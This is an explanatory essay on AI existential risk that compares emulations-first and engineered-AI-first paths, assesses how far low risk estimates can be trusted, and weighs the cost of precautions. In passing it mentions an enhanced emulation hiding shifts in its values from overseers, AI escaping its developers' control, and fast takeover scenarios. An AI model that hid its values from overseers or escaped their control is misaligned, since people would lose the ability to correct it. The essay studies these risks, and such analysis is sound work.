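| Risk if engineered AI comes first (a) | Risk from the emulation transition (e) | Emulations first is safer if b is below | Cut in AI risk the emulations must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 10% | 10% | Never safer | Not possible |
| 30% | 5% | 26.3% | 12% |
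| 30% | 20% | 12.5% | 58% |

The case for emulations coming first is strongest for people who are very worried about engineered AI and fairly relaxed about emulations. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises on careers, thinks emulation research could be extremely valuable for someone pessimistic about other AI, if it makes emulations substantially more likely to arrive first. It also warns that the total risk could be higher if emulations come first, because there would be two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to engineered AI.

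The answer also depends on values, because they affect e. Of the three people in the earlier example, Clara put the risk from an emulation transition at 3%. If a is 10%, she should prefer emulations first whenever b is below 7.2%. David put the risk at 30% because he counts a future of efficient, joyless minds as a catastrophe. That is already higher than a, so he should not prefer emulations first however low b is.

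The estimate of b also has to allow for the possibility that emulations never build engineered AI. If there were a one in three chance that they never did, and a 9% risk otherwise, b would be 6%. With a at 10% and e at 5%, that is still slightly too high to break even.

A small group tried to make this comparison at a two-day workshop that the Singularity Institute held after its 2011 annual summit. Participants gave a roughly 14% chance of a "win" if engineered AI came first, according to the workshop report quoted in the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. If every outcome short of a win counts as a catastrophe, a was about 86%. If e is 5%, it would then be safer for emulations to come first as long as b is below about 85%.

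Yet the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. They decided on the basis of timing, because faster brain research would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The participants called this a tiebreaker, so they presumably thought the other considerations were closely balanced. With a at 86%, that could only be true if they also expected an emulation-first world to end badly most of the time.

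### Why emulations might build safer AI

An accurate emulation of a kind person would already care about other people. The builders of an engineered AI have to design or train that concern into it, and may fail without noticing. 80,000 Hours adds that people have a huge amount of experience understanding one another, which might help them spot an emulation behaving strangely.

Preparation for emulations could also begin before the technology exists. Salamon suggests using what psychologists know to choose whom to scan and to design institutions that give emulations good reasons to behave well. A government could decide years ahead how to test an emulated official and what powers to give her. Such rules are much harder to write for an engineered AI whose character nobody can predict.

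She argues that a lead in developing emulations could give researchers much more time to work out how to make engineered AI safe. The United States, she says, was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead got emulations first and could run them at a thousand times human speed, its researchers would have 4,000 years of thinking time for this work, while their rivals would have four.

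The size of this advantage depends on how fast emulations can run. Damon Binder estimates that they could run at up to about five times human speed, which would turn a four-year lead into 20 years. That would still be useful, but a three-month lead, about the gap between the best AI models and the best open ones in 2025, would become only 15 months. Getting the 4,000 years would require far better hardware than Binder expects the first emulations to have.

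Fast thinking might change how researchers work as well as how much they do. A three-month training run would seem to last 250 years to someone thinking a thousand times faster, which would leave her plenty of time to develop a theory of what the system will do before training ends. Salamon therefore expects emulated researchers to rely more on theoretical understanding and less on brute computing power.

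She also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so from their point of view the computers would stop getting faster. As faster computers made dangerous experiments easier, the people trying to prevent them would speed up too.

Fast emulations could also supervise the engineered AI that came after them. An engineered AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person can do ten weeks of human work in an afternoon, far more than a human reviewer can check by evening. An emulation running at the same speed could keep up, and copies of it could watch many systems at once.

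In chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discusses related advantages of having emulations first. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, he thinks the later transition to engineered AI should be less explosive because the world would already have many fast minds. The AI would probably be easier to control if the gap in ability between it and its overseers were smaller. The leading emulation project might also extend its lead enough to develop AI without much interference from competitors.

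The superorganisms that Shulman described in 2010 might also lower b by enforcing an agreement between rival countries not to cut corners on AI. But the risk that they would impose a tyranny raises e.

### Why they might not

The argument from human values assumes that an emulation copies the person's values accurately. Bostrom objects that preserving someone's values might require a more accurate copy than making a useful worker does. A firm could stop improving an emulated lawyer once she drafted contracts well enough, without checking whether she still felt sympathy for other people. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expects cruder methods to produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before anyone can preserve a whole personality.

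At a 2019 workshop on emulation and AI safety, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, worried about very capable emulations that aren't quite human. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises the discussion and reports that Tallinn asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. A company that preserved its emulated researchers' consciences might then lose the race to build engineered AI to a company that removed them.

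Binder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, is more pessimistic about accuracy. He thinks a first attempt might well produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has faced. He also disputes that emulations would be easier to understand than AI, because developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model and will have spent far more effort testing it.

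Enhancing an emulated person until she becomes superintelligent would be riskier still. Small chemical changes alter personality, and making someone much cleverer would be a far larger change. Her overseers could have trouble telling whether her values had shifted, especially once she was clever enough to hide the shift. Binder doubts she would be a better starting point for a safe superintelligence than an AI whose design its makers control.

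Careless researchers could also think faster as emulations. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2011 workshop, one commenter argued that emulation speeds up work on safe and dangerous AI alike, so it doesn't improve the odds unless careful people control most of the emulations. Another thought the odds would improve, because safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, and today its supporters would need a very large advantage in people and computers to finish first. In a race to build emulations, this commenter argued, a small advantage might be enough, and the winner would have no strong reason to hurry on to engineered AI.

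The second commenter's argument depends on the winner staying ahead. If rivals soon built their own emulations, or stole copies and ran them on insecure computers, they would also have the 4,000 years, and the winner would again have a reason to hurry.

If emulations came first, ordinary people would have less time to prepare for engineered AI. If engineered AI needed another 50 years of research, emulations working a thousand times faster than humans could finish it in about 18 days, which might be too short for a parliament to hold one debate. Biological humans would have to trust the emulations to get the transition to engineered AI right, because nobody thinking at normal speed could check their work. At five times human speed, the research would take ten years, which is easier for institutions to cope with, but the emulations would have less extra time to think about safety.

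Bostrom considers a slower takeoff as a third possible benefit of emulations, alongside human values and better-understood behaviour. Takeoff might be slower because emulations could be less efficient than engineered AI, or could be only faster and more numerous than humans, not qualitatively cleverer. But a slower takeoff gives competitors time to catch up, and he thinks a world divided among several powers would be worse in some ways than a world with one. The reading-group notes add that emulation might arrive abruptly if neuroscience were the last requirement to be met.

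He concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition (e is probably lower than a), but he doesn't know whether the risk of a second transition, b, is low enough to make emulation safer overall. Promoting emulation looks better to someone who doubts that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI, and who worries less about a second transition or a divided world. It also looks better if emulations and engineered AI would arrive at about the same time, because a modest push could then change the order. If the dates in the previous section are right, a modest push wouldn't be enough.

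### Would brain research produce other AI first?

Trying to build emulations first could also hasten engineered AI. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes three routes to human-level AI: building it from the ground up, basing it loosely on the principles of the human brain, and emulating a particular brain. Work on emulation may help developers build the second kind, which researchers call neuromorphic AI.

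Suppose neuroscientists trying to emulate a mouse discover how its brain learns so much from a few examples. An AI company could build that method into its own systems within months, while human emulation was still decades away, and those systems would have one powerful part of a brain without the rest of the person. Bostrom expects efforts at emulation to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produce even a crude emulation, and 80,000 Hours reports that he considers neuromorphic AI less safe than the other kinds. Salamon makes a similar point about her own proposal, noting that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation.

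The usual reply is that people building emulations don't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as someone can photocopy a page of Chinese without being able to read it. Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, raised the worry about spillover at the 2019 workshop and discussed it with Anders Sandberg. They concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because it depends on reproducing what individual neurons do and needn't reveal the whole network's algorithms.

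A commenter in the 2011 discussion similarly argued that a model of a neuron is about as far from a brain-like AI as a transistor is from an ordinary AI, so having the component doesn't give you the design. Another replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, and that a brain is a working example of how to connect them. Researchers could also emulate some of the brain's simpler parts, and perhaps learn from them, long before they could emulate a whole brain.

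The photocopier reply works better for wiring maps than for some other brain research, because a map records connections without explaining how they came about. A reader commenting on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agreed with the post but thought mapping whole brains was beneficial. The reply is weakest for the research that emulation most needs, on the rules by which synapses change. Binder considers these rules the hardest part of emulation, and they are part of how the brain learns, which is probably what an AI developer would most like to copy.

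Research that makes emulations more likely to come first can still increase the overall risk if it also speeds up engineered AI slightly. Suppose emulations have a 10% chance of coming first, and the total risk is 6% if they do and 10% if they don't. The overall risk is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.6%. Now suppose a research programme raises the chance of emulations coming first to 11%, but also speeds up engineered AI, which raises the risk in the other 89% of cases from 10% to 10.1%. The overall risk becomes 0.11 × 6% + 0.89 × 10.1%, or about 9.65%, which is slightly higher than without the programme even though emulations first is still the safer order.

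### What would $100 million buy?

Binder tried to estimate how much a donor could reduce existential risk by spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives. He saw no way for emulations to matter if companies kept developing AI, since emulations would come later and cost far more to run. He therefore considered a world in which human-level AI exists, governments agree to a global moratorium on developing it further, and researchers use the pause to build emulations that help make the next step safe.

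In that world, the donor's money makes a difference only if it brings emulations forward from just after the moratorium collapses to just before. His estimate multiplies these factors:

| Factor | Binder's value |
|---|---|
| Time the $100 million saves in building emulations | 0.3 months |
| Chance that those 0.3 months make the difference, given a moratorium | 0.3% |
| Chance that emulations are useful for safety in principle | 10% |
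| Chance that a global moratorium is feasible, given that they are | 10% |
| Reduction in existential risk if emulations arrive in time | 10 percentage points |

The time saved affects the answer through the second row, so the result is

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

The $100 million would reduce existential risk by three chances in a million, or 0.0003 percentage points. At the same rate, a billion dollars would reduce it by 0.003 percentage points.

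The time saved is so short because Binder expects human-level AI to redo most of the earlier work much faster. If that AI is ten years away, he assumes the whole field will spend about $600 million by then and save two months. A donor's extra $100 million would be about 15% of the total, so it would save 0.3 months. If AI is 20 years away, the field saves three months, but the donor's share falls to about 3%, so the donor saves 0.1 months.

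The 0.3% comes from a simple model of how moratoriums end. Suppose the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing in any month, and emulations take 12 months to build. The chance that it collapses in the short period by which the money brings emulations forward is roughly

h × 0.3 × exp(−12h)

If the moratorium lasts about 100 months on average, the chance that the extra money is what gets emulations ready in time is 0.27%, because they would usually arrive in time without it. If the moratorium lasts about two months, the chance is 0.04%, because the moratorium would usually collapse long before the emulations were ready. The chance is highest, at about 0.9%, when the moratorium lasts 12 months on average, which is how long emulations take to build. Binder lowered the 0.9% to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be that favorable.

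Binder specifies what has to happen for the money to help, but most of his inputs are guesses. He calls his framework "very stylized" and the benefit in the last row "very underconstrained". Raising both of the 10% chances to 30% would make the result nine times as large. Smaller donations also look much better per dollar. He estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months, $100 million would save 0.3 months, and $1 billion would save 0.5 months. He thinks $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion probably would not.

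Binder's calculation covers only the benefit. He separately estimates that the same $100 million would bring engineered AI forward by about a day, since neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and the donation would be a small part of neuroscience funding. He treats a day as too little to matter, but the benefit he calculated, three chances in a million, is also very small, and the money would hasten AI whether or not a moratorium followed. If getting engineered AI a year earlier raised existential risk by one percentage point, getting it a day earlier would raise the risk by about 0.0027 points, nine times the benefit. The two effects would cancel out if a whole year's acceleration added only about 0.1 percentage points of risk.

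## How far can an estimate of one percent or less be trusted?

Robin Hanson's very low estimate of the chance of a fast takeover that destroys humanity rests on an argument about how technology has usually progressed. If that argument contains a mistake, the true risk could be much higher than his estimate. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for such mistakes. It discusses physics experiments that could conceivably destroy the Earth, for which experts had calculated risks of a few in a billion or less.

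### Adding the chance of a mistake

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the condition that the calculation is right. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Take an argument that puts a risk at 0.1%. If it is 90% likely to be sound, and the risk is 5% if it isn't, then

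P(X) = 0.1% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1 = 0.59%

The total is about six times the original 0.1%, and 85% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. More careful work within the same argument would lower the total only slightly, to about 0.5%, even if it reduced the 0.1% to 0.01%.

The possibility of a flawed argument matters more when the original estimate is smaller. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts a risk at one in a billion. They allow a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. By contrast, an estimate of 1% rises only to 1.4% with the doubts used in the first example.

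*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. We learn almost nothing about the real risk from a figure that small, because nobody can be nearly that sure they made no mistake.

### A safety report with a hole in it

One of the paper's cases is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and stars survive them. From this, a 1999 analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion for each year of operation.

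Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this analysis. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only look back from a planet that has survived. They would see a reassuring history even if most planets were destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a risk of less than one in a trillion a year, so the safety case's conclusion held even though its argument was unsound.

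Physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because one type of lithium underwent a reaction that their model left out. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to how often published arguments fail. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is higher. Arguments about future AI are much harder to check than most scientific papers, so the chance that one contains a serious mistake is probably higher than 10%.

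### Does this raise Hanson's estimate?

Hanson's low figure depends heavily on the claim that progress comes in many small steps. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small fraction of its citations, which suggests that progress isn't dominated by a few ideas. He also mentioned that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800.

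The argument could fail even if all of this is true. Citations measure how often researchers mention an idea, not how much power it would give a team that kept it secret. AI might also differ crucially from earlier technologies. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that we can learn things about an unprecedented future from computer science that we can't learn from historical trends. On this view, a program that can plan its way to almost any outcome is probably quite simple, so the path to the first one may be short.

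If we take Hanson's "much less than one percent" in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) to mean 0.1%, the worked example above would raise it to about 0.6%. But the 5% in that example needs its own justification, because once we set Hanson's history aside, we still have to estimate how likely the disaster is on the remaining evidence.

An earlier, very rough estimate gave a project that had pulled far ahead a 22% chance of destroying humanity. The chance of a tiny project outgrowing the world would have to be nearly one in four for the risk to reach 5% overall. That is hard to believe, because the limits on chip supply and training time would remain even if Hanson's history of technology were wrong. A one in twenty chance would give a fallback risk of 1.1% and a corrected total of only 0.2%.

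The table shows how much these two judgements matter when the argument itself gives 0.1%.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Total if the fallback risk is 1% | Total if it is 5% | Total if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 0.59% | 2.1% |
| 70% | 0.37% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

People sometimes choose a fallback figure just by saying that we should be humble. One such claim is that reasonable uncertainty requires at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* objected that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular one is very small. Ignorance alone supports neither figure, and defending either one requires an argument about whether this decade is more likely than others.

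Raising Hanson's figure to allow for mistakes in his reasoning may also count the same doubt twice, which would make the estimate too high. A safety report's calculation can't include the chance that the report is wrong, but a person's degree of belief can. Hanson called his figure a probability "overall", so he may already have included the chance that he was wrong.

A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used two arguments to address the fear that the machine would make black holes. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong and the black holes could grow quickly, ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed very dense stars that astronomers can still see. The arguments from history and from computing power similarly support Hanson's figure, but they aren't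 fully independent, because a discovery that made huge numbers of chips unnecessary could defeat both.

The formula also lowers very high estimates. Someone may have an argument that human extinction is 95% likely. If the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it is unsound, the overall risk is 68%. Anyone who uses the chance of error to raise Hanson's estimate should also use it to lower the estimates of the people most worried about AI.

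### The case against using the numbers at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't rely on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong. The 90% in the worked example is therefore a guess, like the 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor look for a basis on which a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. One possible basis is a reference class, a set of comparable past cases like the accident records that insurers use. For human extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

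A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones should be. Data from nuclear tests helps them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments do about them, and no comparable theory covers either.

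Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record, as ordinarily scored, is very weak evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never gives a figure below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, under a common scoring rule, that the first forecaster is better. Someone who routinely gave 1% for one-in-a-million events could therefore have an excellent record.

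This overstates the difficulty a little, because a test could consist entirely of unlikely events. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. So we can find out whether someone exaggerates rare risks in general, but not whether they exaggerate this one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number nobody can explain is not such a reason. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts, and they think policymakers can use forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs.

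### Deciding without a number

A government has to decide whether or not it trusts an estimate, and its decision implies something about the probability. Ord and colleagues show this for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept an experiment with an expected toll of up to 1,000 deaths, and destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people. The risk then has to be below about one in 6.5 million. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the safety report is flawed, switching the machine on is reasonable only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, is below about 0.15%, even if nobody writes that number down.

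Narayanan and Kapoor make the same kind of judgement when they remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. Governments can safely ignore it only because it is so unlikely.

But this reply does not establish a full estimate. A decision not to act implies only that the risk is below the level at which acting would be worthwhile, and that level depends on the drawbacks of acting and on how bad the disaster would be. Two ministers could both oppose a ban on AI research, one because she thinks the risk is tiny and the other because he thinks a ban would fail.

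Uncertainty also counts against confident advice not to restrict AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident in that claim either. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if the risk is high.

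Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. This is a political principle, and people who worry about AI could argue for the opposite one. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes everyone else to a risk they never agreed to, so perhaps it should have to show that the risk is small. Evidence about AI can't settle which side should bear the burden of proof.

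Other replies are weaker. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that such probabilities make sense, and object only that these estimates have too little support. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy. According to a summary posted with the piece, one benefit is that we can keep track of who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to publish forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor already favour, but it doesn't show that people who predict AI progress accurately can also forecast extinction.

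Narayanan and Kapoor are right that present evidence can't distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. But policymakers can still use probabilities by asking whether a policy would be sensible at both figures.

### How one forecast rose from 3% to 17%

An estimate can depend greatly on the method behind it. For example, Liam Robins, a mathematics student interested in AI policy, raised his probability that AI will doom humanity from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year (Robins 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*).

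Robins starts with a list of eleven reasons why doom might not happen, compiled by Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates. Robins assigns probabilities to most of them and combines these into what he calls his inside view, his estimate before considering anyone else's opinion. It rose from 37.5% to 42.22% as he became more confident that AI as capable as people would arrive by 2040. The AI incidents of 2026 affected his estimate in both directions. They made him doubt that greater intelligence brings better morals, but because of the strong public reaction, he put the chance that people could stop a dangerous system at 30%, up from 20%.

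The much larger change was in how Robins adjusted his inside view. In 2025 he had multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed calm. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) was an earlier version with the same three factors. One of its readers noticed that they multiply to 0.09, so the final answer could never be higher than 9%, whatever Robins thought of Shapira's list. Robins had called them Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds of an event, not its probability. Applied to the odds, they would have given about 5%.

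In 2026 he dropped two of the factors and took a weighted average instead, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% on his own inside view:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

This has the same form as Ord's formula. It gives the superforecasters a 60% chance of being right and uses Robins's own estimate if they're wrong. The case where they're wrong contributes 16.9 of the 17.4 percentage points.

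The table applies four methods to his inside view from each year. The third, averaging the logarithms of the odds, is a weighted version of the geometric mean that Alex Bates used. Robins mentions that he could have adjusted his estimate logarithmically.

| Method | Inside view of 37.5% | Inside view of 42.22% |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the probability by 0.09 (Robins, 2025) | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Multiply the odds by 0.09 | 5.1% | 6.2% |
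| Average the log odds, with 60% of the weight on superforecasters | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Average the probabilities, with the same weights (Robins, 2026) | 15.5% | 17.4% |

Robins's estimate rose by 14 percentage points. A year of new evidence accounts for 0.4 of those points under his old method and about 2 under his new one, and the change of method accounts for the rest. Robins acknowledges this and calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. With 80% on the superforecasters, his answer would have been about 9%. His estimate has also moved quickly before, going from 3% to 8% during a recorded debate that Shapira describes in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*.

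Robins also changed his reference class. In 2025 he compared warnings about AI with all past predictions of doom, which have failed. In 2026 he compared them with warnings from leading experts that their own field might cause extinction, and could think of only one other example, nuclear weapons. Both comparisons are defensible, but they imply very different risks. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that forecasters choose reference classes by intuition. But because Robins published every step, a reader who trusts the superforecasters more than he does can change one number and get a different answer.

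Assuming that progress is sudden or gradual can have a similar effect. In his conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson imagined that human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it comes from one sudden discovery that could happen at any time, the chance that it arrives next year is about 0.5%, which he thought high enough to justify doing something. If it comes from many small steps, most of which remain, the chance for next year is close to zero, although the average wait is the same.

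### What makes an estimate more useful

An estimate is easier to use if the event is clearly defined. Commenting on Robins, the forecaster Peter Wildeford put his probability of doom at 20% to 30% but his probability of extinction below 5%, because people might lose control of their future but survive. Robins averaged his own figure with an estimate of 0.88% for a third event, AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

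The conditions attached to an estimate also matter. A comment on *Stop Talking About P(doom)* suggests giving separate probabilities for human-level AI arriving and for doom if it does.

Anyone giving an estimate should also state what they assume people will do about the danger. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. It may be unlikely to kill us because we would probably deflect it, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. Hanson's estimate relies partly on owners testing and monitoring their AI heavily. If owners took the estimate as a reason to stop, it would no longer apply.

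A range produced by changing the doubtful inputs is more informative than a single figure. In the table for Hanson's argument, the total ran from 0.11% to 6.1%. If a precaution is worthwhile at any risk above 0.05%, nobody needs to narrow that range before acting. If it is worthwhile only above 2%, the range shows that the first questions to work on are how reliable Hanson's history is and how large the risk would be without it.

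Forecasters should also say in advance what would change their minds. Hanson told AI Impacts that he would take the danger more seriously if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence that the design of human brains differs in important ways from that of other primate brains. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model of a great disaster also predicts the right number of smaller ones. For a fast takeover, the smaller events might be AI systems that escape their developers' control for a day, or a laboratory that suddenly moves a year ahead of its rivals. A forecaster who expected one such event in twenty years and saw three in the first two years would have good reason to raise the estimate.

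## Does a risk of about one percent justify precautions?

A 1% chance that AI kills everyone means 3.4 million expected deaths among 340 million Americans. For smaller risks, governments use the value of a statistical life, the amount they will spend per death avoided when they slightly reduce a risk that many people share. At a round $10 million per life, 3.4 million deaths come to $34 trillion. A precaution that lowered the risk from 1% to 0.99% would prevent 34,000 expected deaths, a benefit worth $340 billion.

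The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, the same small cut in risk is worth about $483 billion, or $1,420 per American. This estimate leaves out foreigners, future generations and any damage short of death.

The $483 billion depends on the size of the cut, not on the starting risk, so going from 20% to 19.99% is worth just as much. The starting risk matters because it limits how much risk a precaution can remove. If the risk were 0.01% to begin with, a precaution would have to eliminate it entirely to be worth $483 billion.

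The method works better for small reductions in risk than for large ones. Economists estimate the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death of around 1 in 10,000, which they often infer from the extra wages in dangerous jobs. Someone who would pay $1,420 to avoid that risk may not have $142,000 to avoid a risk a hundred times larger.

Carl Shulman returned to the subject with the philosopher Elliott Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which considers AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's figure for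 AI alone, spread evenly over the century, is also about 1% a decade, though it covers far more than a fast takeover.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that a set of precautions against all three dangers would cost under $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They then compare costs and benefits under assumptions deliberately unfavorable to the precautions. They use the lowest official value of a life at the time, $7 million, and assume that the government pays the full cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year. The benefit is still $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

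The weak point in the argument is the assumption that the precautions would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to picture a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They find this plausible but don't demonstrate it. A much smaller reduction would justify the AI part of the programme, because it costs at most $10 billion. By their cautious estimate, it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 65,000.

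### Do the large spending figures hold up?

The economist Charles Jones argues for far larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins by comparing AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. Jones acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

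Jones's model has a single extinction risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In the March 2025 draft, the best amount to spend each year for the decade is 15.8% of GDP if the risk starts at 1%, 8.3% if it starts at 0.5%, and nothing if it starts at 0.1%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, and in a third of the runs the best amount to spend was zero.

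Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP a year looks much too high, even on his own assumptions. At $85,000 of GDP per person, it would cost each American about $134,000 over ten years. The resulting cut in risk, from 1% to 0.67%, is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The draft seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. When Jones published the paper as a book chapter, he kept the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified.

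With matching units, his main case would justify no spending. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, so each American would pay $85,000 for a benefit worth $25,000. But that result depends on an assumption about how well an enormous programme would work. A small research budget could lower the risk much more per dollar, because it would fund the most promising ideas first. At $14.2 million per life, spending a billion dollars breaks even if it lowers the risk by about two chances in ten million.

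### How much risk is faster growth worth?

AI could also make people richer and healthier, so some economists ask what chance of extinction would be a fair price for it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with one that grows at 30% a year after it. In the second world there is a chance p that everyone dies at once. If W₀ is the total welfare of the slow world and W₁ that of the fast world when nothing goes wrong, the largest acceptable risk is

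p = 1 − W₀/W₁

Everything depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which the model captures in a number θ:

wellbeing from consumption C = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, this becomes the logarithm of C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), so beyond some point extra consumption adds little to it. The table uses a discount rate of 3% a year.

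| θ | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

At Growiec and Prettner's preferred value, a 1% risk is more than three times the acceptable level. But that result depends on the level of subsistence, which is the consumption at which life is worth nothing in the model. Their published figures fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times as much as subsistence, which for an American would make subsistence little more than a dollar a year. People would then already have over 99% of the maximum possible wellbeing, so growth could add almost nothing. If subsistence were instead a hundredth of today's consumption, the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 would be about 6%, and a 1% risk would be well worth taking.

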